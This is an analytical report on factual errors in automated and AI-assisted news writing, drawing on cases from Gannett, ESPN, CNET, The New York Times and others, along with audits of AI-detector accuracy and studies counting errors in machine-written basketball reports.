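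The automated reports continue. A year later, Associated Press' *Netflix beats 2Q profit forecasts* still had a sentence about the change in the share price since January. Associated Press' *Netflix Q2 Earnings Snapshot* (July 2026) omits that sentence but has a different weakness. It says that revenue of $12.56 billion "did not meet Street forecasts" of $12.57 billion. This is true, but the shortfall is only about 0.1%, and a reporter might well have called the revenue in line with forecasts.

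### Stock phrases in school sports reports

In August 2023, Gannett, the largest newspaper company in the United States, began publishing automated reports on high school sports. CNN's *Gannett to pause AI experiment after botched high school sports articles* reported that one of them, in the Columbus Dispatch, opened with placeholders for "winning team mascot" and "losing team mascot", in capitals and brackets, instead of the two soccer teams' nicknames. Other reports contained phrases such as "close encounters of the athletic kind".

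The supplier was Lede AI. Despite the name, its product is a template system much like the Riverton one, as co-founder Jay Allred explained in On the Media's *The Story Behind Gannett's AI Debacle*. The scores come from ScoreStream, a service that often gets them from fans. Allred said that a person had written every word in the database and that two others had checked it.

The placeholders came from bugs in custom code that Lede AI had written for Gannett in a hurry, which left some mascot names unfilled. The same bugs produced stories with two opening paragraphs that gave identical facts in slightly different words. The odd phrases were not a malfunction; Allred said that "a human being wrote" the "close encounters" line.

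The line was already old. Micah Loewinger, who interviewed Allred, searched that year's articles on Richland Source, the Ohio news site that Allred also runs, and found more than 140 with the phrase or a similar one. Allred agreed that it had been in the code for years. It became a national joke only when a large chain published it. This happened within about a week, since the Dispatch's automated reports had apparently begun on August 18, according to Awful Announcing (2023).

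The software repeated the same forced jokes in match reports across the country. CNN found identical wording in Gannett papers in several states, including "cruise-control" wins and teams that "took victory away from" their opponents. Many reports gave the date of the game several times in a few paragraphs. The Washington Times (2023) found a report that described a soccer scoreboard as "in hibernation". Ohio's Ashland Source published a report that two football teams that failed to score before halftime had each "authored its Rip Van Winkle imitation".

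Some of this strain comes from the data. When the feed contains little except the score in each quarter, a template author can make the stories differ only by varying the wording. Allred said that readers often asked for longer stories with players' names and photographs, which a feed of scores doesn't contain.

Gannett paused the project in every market where it was using Lede AI's service. The Dispatch added a note to several stories saying it had corrected "errors in coding, programming or style". Engadget's *USA Today's publisher had to update all of the sports posts* reports that Gannett had to recheck every story the software had written. Lede AI deleted the phrases that people had mocked.

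The style was still in use in August 2026, when Richland Source's *Madison spanks Caledonia River Valley* (2026), a page of football briefs, reported one scoreless quarter in which "offense was nothing but a rumor" and another in which neither team could "dent the scoreboard". The Washington Times had found the second phrase in a Milwaukee newspaper three years earlier.

Some of the brief's stock phrases are also misleading. Mt. Gilead led Upper Sandusky 19-3 at halftime and 27-17 after three quarters. Upper Sandusky scored the only eight points of the fourth quarter and lost 27-25. The brief says Mt. Gilead "finally found a way" to win, which suggests the team had been struggling to get ahead. It also says "the die was already cast" when Upper Sandusky rallied late, although a field goal would have given Upper Sandusky the lead. The scores in the brief are consistent, so an editor who checked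 only the numbers would find nothing wrong.

### A farewell match without the farewell

On September 8, 2024, the San Diego Wave lost 4-1 at home to the North Carolina Courage in the National Women's Soccer League. It was the last professional match for Alex Morgan, who had won two World Cups with the United States and had announced her retirement three days earlier. Morgan had a penalty saved and left the field in tears early in the first half as 26,516 people applauded.

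ESPN had started publishing AI-generated reports on the league that week. Its 215-word account gave the score and the goals and named a defender, Kennedy Wesley, as the standout player, but did not mention Morgan. Awful Announcing (2024) pointed out the omission that night, while conceding that everything in the report might well be accurate.

The short length was no excuse, because Field Level Media's *Wave fall to Courage in Alex Morgan's farewell match* (2024), a brief sports agency report, has both the farewell and the final score in its first sentence. ABC News' *Alex Morgan says goodbye in San Diego to crowd of 26,500*, an AP report, also opens with the farewell, describing Morgan waving to the crowd. The human accounts are slightly inconsistent, though, about whether Morgan played for 13 minutes, 15 minutes or into the 16th.

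The model probably left out the retirement because it was given only match statistics, which wouldn't include an announcement made three days earlier. That doesn't explain why it also left out the saved penalty by the home team's captain. Match records normally include penalties, and this one would have deserved a mention even if it had not been the captain's last match.

ESPN had promised that a human editor would review each report for quality and accuracy. The editor either didn't notice that Morgan was missing or didn't think it mattered. ESPN had published a separate article about the farewell by one of its writers and linked to it at the side of the automated report. ESPN added a mention of Morgan to the report the following morning, about 12 hours after publishing it.

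### Wrong explanations at CNET

CNET quietly began publishing machine-written articles in November 2022. They were personal finance explainers, not news reports, but they were short and an editor was supposed to check each one. In January 2023, after other outlets noticed the articles, editor-in-chief Connie Guglielmo defended the project and cited some of them as examples. Futurism's *CNET's Article-Writing AI Is Already Publishing Very Dumb Errors* (2023) found three errors in one of these, an article on compound interest.

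According to the article, a saver who deposits $10,000 at 3 percent will "earn $10,300" in the first year. The saver would earn $300, and $10,300 would be the balance at the end of the year. Because the arithmetic is correct and the mistake is in the word "earn", someone checking the article's numbers with a calculator might well have missed it.

The second error was the article's claim that someone who borrows $25,000 for a car at 4 percent will pay "a flat $1,000 in interest per year". Lenders usually charge interest only on the amount still owed, which falls with every payment. On a five-year loan with equal monthly payments, the interest would be about $916 in the first year and $118 in the last. The total would be about $2,600, roughly half what the article implied.

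The third error was a claim that one-year certificates of deposit, a type of savings product, add interest only once, at the end of the year. Some add it daily or monthly. After Futurism contacted CNET, its staff corrected all three errors and a fourth, about the difference between two ways of stating an interest rate. Gizmodo counted at least five significant inaccuracies in the correction, including a second example that repeated the first mistake.

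CNET then reviewed all 77 articles and corrected 41 of them, or 53 percent. The figure is unusual because CNET checked every article, whereas most cases become public when someone happens to notice one bad story. The corrections varied widely in seriousness, so the figure should not be read as an error rate for the software. Guglielmo said a small number of articles needed substantial correction. Several had minor problems such as incomplete company names, transposed numbers or vague language.

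The software may not have made all the mistakes, because editors wrote the outlines and added to the drafts before publication. CNET described the program only as an "internally designed AI engine" and said it was not ChatGPT, so it is unclear what kind of language model, if any, wrote the drafts. Without a similar review of explainers that the staff wrote unaided, the figure can't show whether automation increased the number of errors, but it does show that CNET's editing let many through. Before the review, Guglielmo had said that an editor with expertise in the subject had checked every article.

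### How a summary becomes a quotation

On April 14, 2026, The New York Times published a fabricated quotation from Pierre Poilievre, the Canadian opposition leader, about members of Parliament who had switched to the governing Liberals. It also ran in print, on page A7, according to Pixel Envy's *The New York Times Published an A.I.-Fabricated Quote Attributed to Pierre Poilievre*. In a correction on May 1, the newspaper said that the remark was an AI-generated summary of Poilievre's views that "A.I. rendered as a quotation", and that the reporter should have checked it.

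Tobitt gives both the false quotation and the real remarks that replaced it:

| | False quotation | Real remarks |
|---|---|---|
| Occasion | A speech in March | A speech in April |
| Name for the members | "turncoats" | "a member of Parliament" who breaks a promise to voters |
| What should happen | They should resign "tonight" and stand in a by-election | Voters "should be able to petition to throw them out" |

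In the false quotation, Poilievre calls on politicians to resign of their own accord, whereas in the real speech he proposed a way for voters to remove them. The sentence would therefore have been inaccurate even without the quotation marks. In their note, which Willison (2026) reproduces, the editors add that Poilievre did not use the word "turncoats" in the speech.

A reader questioned the quotation on Bluesky, a social network, the day after publication, according to an article from the Canadian magazine The Walrus that appears in Unpublished's *The New York Times Got Caught Using AI Hallucinations in Its Reporting*. The Times corrected the quotation 16 days after the reader's post. The correction doesn't identify the AI tool or what the reporter asked it to do, and the Times told Columbia Journalism Review that it had no further comment.

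Other cases fill in more of the process. A constructed example from Riverton shows the usual steps:

1. The coach writes a long post about the match. It includes the sentences "I told them at halftime nobody was leaving early. We tackled a lot better after that."
2. A reporter asks a language model for the main points. The model answers that the coach credits a halftime talk about commitment for the better defence. As a paraphrase, this is tolerable.
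3. The paraphrase turns into speech: "Our commitment after halftime made the difference." The model may write it that way, especially if the reporter asked for key quotes. Or the reporter may add the quotation marks later, working from notes that no longer show which words are the coach's.
4. The sentence goes into the draft next to the coach's name. An editor sees a plausible remark, on the right subject, from a person who really did comment on the match.

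This error is almost the reverse of attribution drift, in which a statement loses its speaker. Here the story names the speaker but changes the words. That can be harder for an editor to question, because a named speaker and quotation marks are normally signs of careful reporting.

Benj Edwards, who covered AI for the technology site Ars Technica, has described how paraphrases by ChatGPT became quotations in a story he worked on in early 2026. He was adding material from a blog post by Scott Shambaugh, a software engineer, to an existing draft. He tried to extract exact quotations for an outline with an experimental AI tool, but it refused to process the post, which described harassment. Edwards then pasted the text into ChatGPT to find out why and "inadvertently ended up with a paraphrased version of Shambaugh's words". The paraphrases went into the outline, and Edwards used them as quotations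 without checking them against the blog post.

Edwards had asked for exact quotations. The blog post was available throughout, and searching it for each quotation would have exposed the problem in seconds. Edwards was working while ill. Ars Technica apologised to Shambaugh and to readers, and fired Edwards. Its editor-in-chief, Ken Fisher, said that a review of recent work had found no other problems.

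Peter Vandermeersch, a former chief executive of the publisher Mediahuis Ireland, repeatedly published false quotations on a blog about journalism. He used ChatGPT, Perplexity and Google's Gemini to summarise reports, wrote from the summaries and "wrongly put words into people's mouths" that should have been paraphrases. Menno van den Bos, a journalist at the Dutch newspaper NRC, found quotations that could not be verified in 15 of 53 posts, or 28 percent. As at CNET, the whole body of work was checked, but this rate describes one blogger's habits and is weak evidence about newsrooms. Vandermeersch had noticed false quotations in two articles in late 2025 and had not corrected them.

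In May 2026 a journalist at the Danish newspaper Berlingske used an AI tool to summarise experts' quotations from an earlier Berlingske article. The tool never received the article but produced results anyway, including invented experts. The newspaper removed a section of seven paragraphs, corrected two other quotations and suspended the journalist. Tom Jensen, the editor-in-chief, said the journalist had broken rules against letting AI write articles and against using its output without human checks.

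Without the earlier article, the tool had no source to write from, and apparently nothing alerted the journalist. Software could prevent this failure by not running when an attachment is missing, but that check would not have helped Edwards, who had supplied the full text.

### Invented facts and people

A missing source also seems to explain the errors in a fact box that the Danish newspaper Politiken published in May 2025. The box accompanied a feature about an author and contained false claims about their books and prizes. Politiken had a tool for writing fact boxes from its own archive, but editor-in-chief Amalie Kestler said that someone had used an open AI tool instead and that nobody had checked the result.

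The published correction attributes the errors to the testing of new editorial tools, which it describes as based on Politiken's archive. A reader who saw only the correction would probably conclude that the archive tool had invented the prizes. On Kestler's account, however, the case shows what can happen when a model writes without the archive, and is no evidence that the archive tool is unreliable. According to both accounts, the required human check did not take place.

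Websites with little visible editing have quoted people who don't exist. In June 2026, Josh Richman of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, listed five nonexistent EFF experts whom a site called News-USA Today had quoted in the previous two months. According to the links in his post, which appears in Techdirt's *Hallucinations*, the articles covered subjects including police cameras, a son missing in Japan and a 3D model of a video game character.

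EFF tried the contacts listed on the site and got no answer. The site then published a story on June 9 that quoted an EFF executive director named Jared Cohen, who also doesn't exist. Richman attributes the fake staff to AI. That is a reasonable inference, because the site quotes so many interchangeable experts in unrelated stories that a model seems to be inventing one wherever a story would usually quote an expert. But the site has not explained how it produces its articles, and a person could have invented the names. EFF knows who works there, so the case is strong evidence that the quotations are false but weaker evidence that AI produced them.

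The case also came to light in an unusual way, because the invented experts supposedly worked for an organisation that tracks its press coverage. If the site had invented a bystander or a neighbour, no employer could have objected.

### Leftover chatbot text

Published text sometimes contains evidence of AI use. In May 2026, a Telegraph article about Donald Trump's dealings with Xi Jinping contained a paragraph offering two more subheadings to "maintain that authoritative, broadsheet pace". The newspaper removed the paragraph and declined to comment. In July, the British local news site Bristol Live left a chatbot's reply at the end of a Facebook post. The reply described the text as rewritten into a "punchy, scannable format" and offered to shorten it further. Readers pointed it out in the comments.

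In April, the website Space Daily published an article that opened with a chatbot's statement that it now had "all the verified sources I need" and would write the article with four or five links. The statement is not evidence that anyone verified the sources, because a model can produce those words without checking anything.

These fragments show that someone copied text from a chatbot and that nobody read the article carefully before publication, but not how much of it the chatbot wrote or whether the rest is accurate. In July 2026, Marie Claire Australia left a comparison of two phrasings in an article about a film. Its publisher said the reporter had used AI only to refine the wording, which company policy allowed.

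## Counts of errors in newspapers

To estimate how common errors are, researchers need a sample of articles chosen without regard to complaints. Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025), in *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, collected 186,507 articles that 1,528 American newspapers published online between June 15 and September 15, 2025. Their software downloaded up to 50 recent articles from each newspaper about twice a week.

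The team ran every article through Pangram, a commercial AI detector that estimates from the text alone whether a language model wrote it. Pangram labelled 90.9 percent of the articles human-written, 5.2 percent AI-generated and 3.9 percent mixed, meaning that some passages looked human and others machine-written. The articles averaged roughly 600 words, so many were longer than a short news item.

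The labels don't distinguish template systems from language models. People write the sentences in a template, so a detector that looks for the style of language models could well label an earnings report generated from a template as human-written.

### Where the detector found AI text

Weather articles had the highest average AI score, at 27.7 percent, followed by science and technology at 16.1 percent and health at 11.7 percent. Crime and justice averaged 5.2 percent. Results also varied widely by owner. Pangram flagged more than 15 percent of articles as AI-generated or mixed at the chains Boone Newsmedia and CherryRoad Media, but less than 1 percent at Hearst. At Advance Publications, which discloses its use of AI for weather reports, it flagged 81 percent of weather articles.

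Small papers had more AI text on average. Pangram flagged 9.3 percent of articles at papers with a circulation below 100,000 and 1.7 percent at larger ones. The median small paper had 2.9 percent of its articles flagged, against 1.8 percent for the median large paper, so most of the difference comes from a minority of small papers that use AI heavily. Russell and colleagues had circulation figures for only half of the papers, and 24 of those were large.

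Newspapers seldom tell readers when they use AI. The researchers read 200 flagged articles, each from a different newspaper, and found that seven disclosed the use of AI. Twelve of the newspapers had a public policy allowing AI, two had one prohibiting it and 186 had none. In the conference version, which Russell and colleagues published in July 2026, five of 100 articles disclosed AI use.

### The accuracy check

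The researchers also reviewed 100 articles labelled AI-generated and 100 labelled human-written. They found at least one hallucinated claim in 41 of the AI-labelled articles and in five of the human-labelled ones. Typical errors were fabricated quotations, incorrect statistics and misdated events.

Because the samples are only 100 articles each, the 95 percent confidence intervals are wide, at about 32 to 51 percent for the AI-labelled articles and 2 to 11 percent for the human-labelled ones. The intervals do not overlap, so chance is very unlikely to explain the whole difference. The figure in the paper's abstract, that AI-labelled articles are 8.2 times more likely to contain such a claim, is much less certain, because the data fit any ratio from about 3 to 20.

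AI-labelled articles had a high error rate, but there were few of them. The table applies the audit's percentages to 10,000 articles:

| Pangram's label | Articles | Share with a hallucinated claim | Articles with a hallucinated claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-generated | 524 | 41% | 215 |
| Human-written | 9,085 | 5% | 454 |
| Mixed | 391 | not checked | unknown |

AI-labelled articles with a hallucinated claim make up about 2.1 percent of all articles, and human-labelled ones about 4.5 percent. Leaving mixed articles aside, the 5 percent of articles that Pangram labelled AI-generated account for roughly a third of those with a hallucinated claim, and human-labelled articles account for the rest.

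The estimate of a third depends heavily on the five human-labelled articles. The AI-labelled articles account for slightly more than half of the total if the true error rate for human-labelled articles is 2 percent, but less than a fifth if it is 11 percent. The mixed articles add more uncertainty. If their error rate is between those of the other two groups, articles with any AI text account for 34 to 45 percent of the total.

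These figures count articles and not errors, so a story with one wrong date weighs as much as a story with three invented quotations.

### Other explanations for the gap

The two groups of 100 articles weren't matched by newspaper or topic. AI-labelled articles come disproportionately from particular small papers, which may have few editors. If those papers also make more mistakes in human-written articles, part of the gap in errors isn't due to AI. One outlet in the audit, the Argonaut, had only AI-generated articles under the names of invented reporters. A site like that would probably be unreliable however it produced its text.

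Matching would probably narrow the gap. It would close the gap entirely only if human writers at the same papers put hallucinated claims in about two out of five articles, which seems unlikely given that the typical errors include fabricated quotations.

The audit's data would allow a better comparison. Russell and colleagues collected 20,132 articles by ten reporters who had worked both before and after ChatGPT's release. Pangram flagged almost none of the articles from before the release and 40 percent of those from 2025. Fact-checking each reporter's older and newer articles would hold the writer constant, and often the newspaper and subject too. The researchers used these articles to track the spread of AI, not to measure accuracy.

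Press releases are another complication. *Nearly 50% of press releases are now AI-written* (Aerts, 2026), an analysis for Pangram Labs, reports that 48 percent of releases on the distribution service PR Newswire contained AI text in June 2026. If a newspaper reprints such a release, the article will be labelled AI-generated even if nobody on the newspaper's staff used AI. One article with an AI label in the audit's appendix has the headline "Arkansas Department of Agriculture to host NASDA Annual Meeting", which reads very much like a press release. The newspaper is still responsible for any false claim in a release it reprints, but its mistake was to print the claim without checking it.

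Pangram labelled an article in the Calexico Chronicle human-written, but the researchers thought it contained an AI-generated quotation, probably supplied by the person quoted.

The paper describes the accuracy check only as a manual review. It doesn't explain what evidence the reviewers needed to call a claim hallucinated, or whether they knew how Pangram had labelled each article. A reviewer who knew might search harder for errors in the AI-labelled group. Even with the labels hidden, reviewers might have recognised AI-written articles, since earlier work by three of the paper's authors showed that people who often use ChatGPT are good at recognising its prose.

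An unverifiable claim can also be true. If a reporter phones Riverton's coach and prints the answer, a reviewer may not find the quotation anywhere else. Outside reviewers usually can't see the reporter's notes either, so they can't confidently judge whether the quotation is accurate. Publishing all 41 cases with the evidence against each claim would let other people judge how many were false and how many only lacked support.

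Some of the authors work for Pangram Labs, including Bradley Emi and Max Spero, who wrote the technical report that introduced the detector. The company benefits if newspapers worry about undetected AI text. This makes independent tests more valuable, though it is not evidence that the count is wrong.

### When the detector is wrong

Pangram estimates that its false-positive rate on news, the share of human-written articles it wrongly flags as AI-written, is 0.001 percent. Russell and colleagues also cite a test by Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas that put the rate at 0.08 percent. In their own check, Russell and colleagues ran Pangram on 5,029 opinion pieces that three national newspapers had published before December 2022, when hardly anyone was writing with ChatGPT. It flagged five, or 0.1 percent.

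Tests outside the audit also suggest that false positives are rare. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) ran 200 human texts, 50 of them news articles, through two commercial detectors, Pangram and GPTZero, and neither flagged any. Fifty articles are too few to rule out a moderate error rate, since a detector that wrongly flags 5 percent of news articles would still have about a 1 in 13 chance of flagging none of them. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) tested Pangram 4.1, a later version than the audit's, which flagged none of 9,687 human documents and caught 97 percent of fully AI-generated ones. Several members of that team also co-wrote the audit, including one from Pangram.

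Even a low false-positive rate matters when AI text is rare. At a rate of 0.1 percent, Pangram would wrongly flag about 170 of the audit's human-written articles, or 1 percent of the 17,059 it flagged. At The New York Times, The Washington Post and The Wall Street Journal, it flagged only 0.7 percent of news articles, so the same error rate would account for about one flag in seven.

Researchers can correct a count for both kinds of error if they know how often each occurs. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026), which treats a detector's score as a noisy measurement and not as a label, describes earlier work that applied such a correction to Pangram:

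> true share = (flagged share − false-positive rate) ÷ (detection rate − false-positive rate)

The audit flagged 5.2 percent of articles. If the detector has a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent and a detection rate of 97 percent, the true share is about 5.3 percent. If the false-positive rate were 2 percent, the true share would be about 3.4 percent. The audit's total is therefore fairly reliable if Pangram performs as well on local news as it does in tests.

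It is harder to be sure which articles belong in that total. Russell and colleagues ran GPTZero on 500 articles that Pangram had labelled human and 500 it had labelled AI-generated. GPTZero gave the same label to 490 of the first group but only 392 of the second. If those rates held across the whole collection, GPTZero would flag about 4.1 percent of all articles from the AI-labelled group and another 1.8 percent from the much larger human-labelled group. The two detectors would report similar totals, but Pangram would have labelled nearly a third of the articles GPTZero flagged as human. This estimate is rough because it depends on only ten disagreements in the human-labelled group and because GPTZero may define mixed text differently.

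"Mixed" labels are generally less reliable than "AI" labels. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested both detectors on essays from before ChatGPT. Both had very low false-positive rates for the "AI" label, but Pangram's rate was much higher when "mixed" labels also counted. The audit's figure of 5.2 percent for AI-generated articles is therefore more reliable than its combined figure of 9.1 percent.

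### Why short items are harder to classify

Many detectors score each token (a word or part of a word) and then average the scores. An average of 50 scores varies more from text to text than an average of 200, just as 50 coin tosses are more likely than 200 to give 60 percent heads. A short human text is therefore more likely than a long one to resemble AI text by chance.

Janga and Zhan (2026), in *How Short Is Too Short?*, work out the size of this effect. Suppose a detector flags any text that scores above a threshold, and its developers chose the threshold by testing texts of length *n₀*. If human texts have the same average score at every length, the false-positive rate at length *n* is:

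> 1 − Φ(z × √(n ÷ n₀))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and z is 1.645 when the developers aim for a rate of 5 percent. The table compares the formula with Janga and Zhan's results for Binoculars, a detector that compares how predictable a text is to two language models. The last column shows how much AI text Binoculars detected after the researchers reset the threshold for each length to keep false positives near 5 percent.

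| Length in tokens | Approximate words | False positives, formula | False positives, Binoculars | AI texts caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 150 | 5% | 7% | 59% |
| 100 | 75 | 12% | 19% | 29% |
| 50 | 40 | 21% | 17% | 22% |
| 10 | 8 | 36% | 29% | 11% |

The 45-word Riverton report would be slightly longer than the texts in the 50-token row. At that length, Binoculars either labels many human-written texts as AI or misses most AI text, depending on the threshold.

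Another detector, which measured how predictable each text was to the older model GPT-2, had the opposite problem. Short human texts scored as less predictable than long ones, and the false-positive rate fell from 5.8 percent at 200 tokens to 3.5 percent at 50. But even with a threshold set for 50 tokens, the detector caught only about 10 percent of AI texts.

Pangram is a trained classifier and far more accurate than either of these, so the percentages don't apply to the audit. But the strongest evidence for its accuracy comes from longer texts; the documents in Desai and colleagues' collection averaged 751 words. Its error rate on 50-word news items could be considerably higher. Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, which used another Pangram model, found detectors suitable for tracking overall trends but cautioned against treating a single page's result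 as definitive. That caution applies even more to a two-sentence match report.

### Counts from 2026

The audit's website, AI News Audit (2025), added articles published up to June 12, 2026, and rescored the whole collection with a newer version of Pangram. The announcement repeats the figure of about 9 percent for the summer of 2025 but gives no overall share for the newer articles.

Desai and colleagues tested detectors on 1,000 news articles published after the release of the models in their study. Pangram labelled 812 of them human. The researchers gathered the articles to compare detectors, not to estimate a national rate, so the remaining 19 percent doesn't show how much news AI now contributes to.

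*From Perceptions To Evidence* (2026) applied a classifier to random samples from three Turkish newspapers and estimated that ChatGPT had rewritten or revised about 2.5 percent of items since 2023. The share in January 2026 was about the same as in 2023. A classifier that wrongly flagged 2.5 percent of human-written articles would give the same result if the newspapers had used no AI, so this estimate is much weaker than the American one.

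Semafor's *AI writing has already begun to appear on the opinion pages* covered a month of guest essays in three leading publications. Pangram labelled 10 of the 310 essays AI-generated and another 40 partly AI-generated. Outside contributors write these essays, which are much longer than short news items. None of the four updates measures accuracy, so the audit's 200 articles remain the main evidence on errors.

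### How often human journalists make errors

The audit's figure of 5 percent for human-labelled articles looks very low beside older research on newspapers. In a 2005 study, Scott Maier of the University of Oregon sent 4,800 articles from 14 American newspapers to the people and institutions cited as primary sources, according to Neue Zürcher Zeitung's *More errors in US newspapers* (2006). These sources found errors in 61 percent of the articles. Porlezza and Russ-Mohl, who study journalism, note that this total includes subjective errors, such as misplaced emphasis. Nearly half of the articles contained factual errors.

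Other studies that surveyed sources had similar results. Mitchell Charnley, who began this line of research in the 1930s, found errors in 46 percent of reports. Jonathan Stray reproduces a table from Maier's paper that gives 47 percent for a 1980 study and 55 percent for one in 1999. In Nieman Reports' *Let's Talk*, Maier describes an audit of 22 newspapers that he conducted with Philip Meyer, which found errors in more than 59 percent of local news and feature stories. Poynter (2012) reports that Italian sources found factual errors in 51.9 percent of stories, most often misquotations and inaccurate headlines. Human reporters also get quotations wrong, although changing a few words is less serious than inventing a whole statement.

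The gap between 5 percent and about 50 percent comes mainly from how the researchers looked for errors. Maier asked people involved in the events, who could see when a reporter had misspelled a name, printed the wrong job title or given an incorrect age. An outside reviewer would miss most of those errors and might not call them hallucinations anyway, so the audit almost certainly undercounts ordinary mistakes in both groups of articles.

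Tillinghast found in *Source Control and Evaluation of Newspaper Inaccuracies* that some sources judge even factual matters by what they think ought to be true. A council member, for example, may call a correct figure wrong because it makes the council look bad. Maier's surveys relied on the sources' word, so their error counts are probably somewhat too high.

Published corrections miss most of the errors that sources find in newspaper stories. In a later study by Maier, which Slate describes, sources found 2,615 factual errors in 1,220 stories, and the newspapers corrected only 23 of those stories. That is less than 2 percent, whereas CNET corrected more than half of its machine-written articles after rereading all of them. *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text* (2026) notes that researchers have recently focused on errors by language models and paid little attention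 to human errors. Its categories of human error come from published corrections, which cover only the small fraction of mistakes that newspapers acknowledge.

Because the audit and Maier define errors differently, comparing the audit's 41 percent with Maier's 61 percent does not show that language models are more accurate than reporters. The estimate that AI-labelled articles account for a third of the errors also depends on the definition. If half of human-written articles contain a factual error by Maier's standard, AI-labelled articles would make up only about a tenth of all faulty articles, even if every one of them had an error. AI-labelled articles account for a larger share of the more serious failures, such as fabricated quotations, if the audit's reviewers judged those correctly.

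A fairer comparison would send both kinds of article to the people named in them, as Maier did with newspaper stories. The person quoted is usually the best judge of whether a quotation is real. But researchers would have to count unanswered questionnaires carefully, because some may be unanswered because the language model invented the source.

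## Tests of accuracy against documents and data

Reviewers of published articles seldom have the reporter's source material to check against. Researchers can avoid this problem by giving a system a box score or a set of documents and checking each sentence it writes against that material.

These tests count errors in unedited output, and the result depends on how the researchers define an error. Some studies count a claim as an error if it is true but missing from the source, while others don't. The share of texts with at least one error also means little unless readers know how long the texts are.

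### Marking errors in basketball reports

In the tests closest to automated match reporting, a system writes about a game from its statistics. Thomson and Reiter (2020), in *A Gold Standard Methodology for Evaluating Accuracy in Data-To-Text Systems*, describe a method for checking such reports, which later studies have adapted. Three people who know basketball read each report separately, mark every mistake, assign it to a category and write a correction. The researchers then merge the three versions and keep what most annotators agreed on.

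Their demonstration text, which they assembled from the output of several systems, describes a 2014 game between the Memphis Grizzlies and the Phoenix Suns. The final score is correct, but the text has 12 errors in five sentences. The examples in the table come from that text, and the counts come from the main experiment, which covered 21 other reports.

| Category | Example | Errors in 21 reports |
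|---|---|---|
| Number | 59 first-half points for the Grizzlies, who scored 46 | 184 |
| Name, including places and days | "Monday" for a Wednesday game | 105 |
| Word | Marc Gasol "leading" the Grizzlies, when Mike Conley scored more | 80 |
| Context | Isaiah Thomas "added" 15 points, as if he played for the Grizzlies and not the Suns | 19 |
| Not checkable | A player's scoring average up to that point in the season | 6 |
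| Other | | 3 |
| No majority on the category | | 21 |

The 21 reports averaged 289 words and contained 418 errors in total, about 20 per report or seven per 100 words. Three neural systems from 2017 to 2020 wrote them, so the total is now mainly of historical interest. Thomson and Reiter thought published sports stories could have at most one error each, and preferably no more than one in every ten stories.

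The categories are still useful because they separate mistakes that need different checks. An editor who compared Thomas's 15 points with the box score would find the number correct, but would notice the context error only by knowing or looking up which team he played for.

Some mistakes fit more than one category. If a report credits Lou Williams with 30 points and 6 rebounds that belong to Solomon Hill, it has either two wrong numbers or one wrong name. Annotators choose the reading that gives fewer errors, so the totals are conservative. They also mark only what is false of the real game, so a correct guess about the Suns' next opponent would not count as an error, even if the system had no data to support it.

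All three annotators agreed on 124 of the 184 number errors but on only 29 of the 80 word errors. When one annotator disagreed, that person had usually overlooked a real error. A study with a single annotator will therefore tend to miss some errors, especially word errors.

Good annotators are hard to find. Of the 18 people who tried a qualifying exercise, ten made no effort, four failed, and three eventually did the work. Reiter and Thomson (2020), in *Shared Task on Evaluating Accuracy in Natural Language Generation*, estimate that an experienced annotator can need 30 minutes to check a 300-word text.

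Software could save that time by doing the checking. Thomson and Reiter tested a program that extracts facts from a report and compares them with the box score. It caught 34 percent of the number errors and 39 percent of the name errors, but couldn't detect other categories of error. More than four in ten of the number errors it reported weren't errors, according to the annotators. Developers had been publishing scores above 90 percent on this measure. The program missed an invented halftime score because the data listed points by quarter, so there was no halftime entry to compare.

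*Generation Challenges* (2021) describes a competition to build better checkers. The organisers annotated 90 basketball texts by the same procedure, gave entrants 60 and held back 30 for the final test.

### Language models and a log of 450 plays

Sundararajan, Sripada and Reiter (2025), in *Input Matters*, used an adapted version of the method to test two 2024 language models, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen2.5-72B. They chose 30 professional basketball games from December 2024 and January 2025, after both models' release, so that the models couldn't have seen reports of the games in training. For each game, the models received a play-by-play log of more than 450 entries and had to summarise it in about 450 words.

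Each model got each log in three formats: the original, with a short description of each play; a table with separate columns for the player, action, distance and score; and JSON, which labels every item and groups the items belonging to one play. One of the researchers checked all 180 summaries by hand and found 3,312 errors, about 18 per summary.

| Format of the log | Length in tokens | Llama, errors per 100 words | Qwen, errors per 100 words |
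|---|---|---|---|
| Original descriptions | 13,000 | 7.05 | 6.04 |
| Table | 28,000 | 3.20 | 2.92 |
| JSON | 70,000 to 80,000 | 2.17 | 2.14 |

Putting the log into JSON removed about two thirds of the errors, even though it made the prompt more than five times as long. Some of the gain may come from having players' full names. The original log shortens names to forms like "L. James", while the other two formats give them in full. With the original log, Qwen sometimes named players who weren't on either team. The experiment therefore tests the effect of full names as well as clearer structure, though a newsroom would benefit from both.

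Even the JSON summaries fell well short of Thomson and Reiter's standard. None of the 180 summaries was free of errors, and the cleanest still had about one per 100 words. If errors occurred at random at the average JSON rate, about two in three 50-word items would contain at least one. That share is probably too high for a simple match report, because a model working from the ten numbers in the Riverton table has much less to mix up.

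The models often misreported the game data but seldom went beyond it. Wrong numbers made up 42 percent of Llama's errors and 24 percent of Qwen's. Wrong descriptions of events, such as calling a jump shot a layup, made up roughly another third for each model. Claims that could not be checked against the game data, such as a "third straight victory", accounted for only about 1 percent. These results are surprising if missing information is the main reason for false claims, because a model with a complete log should then get the figures right and go wrong mostly on causes and significance.

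Some of these mistakes involved arithmetic. Llama credited LeBron James and Anthony Davis with 63 points between them when they had 77, and reported a 10-0 run in a stretch when one team scored six points and the other seven. It calculated players' points despite instructions not to. A newsroom could do the sums in ordinary code first, as template systems do, and put the results in the prompt.

Other mistakes did not involve arithmetic. In one summary, the Lakers "tied" the game with a three-point shot that did not level the score. Elsewhere, both models credited James with baskets that his less famous teammate Knecht had scored. A preference for likely text would explain the second error, since James's name follows phrases like "a series of baskets from" far more often than Knecht's does.

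Sundararajan and colleagues also marked opinions that the log couldn't support, such as "flashes of brilliance" and "relentless efforts". Qwen produced these about twice as often as Llama. A second annotator checked nine of the summaries and agreed on 96 percent of the number errors but only 31 percent of the subjective wording, so the counts of opinions are much less reliable than the counts of number errors.

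Across all formats, the two models averaged about four errors per 100 words, compared with seven for the older systems in 2020. This difference isn't a fair measure of progress, because the older systems worked from summary statistics and the language models worked from a log of individual plays.

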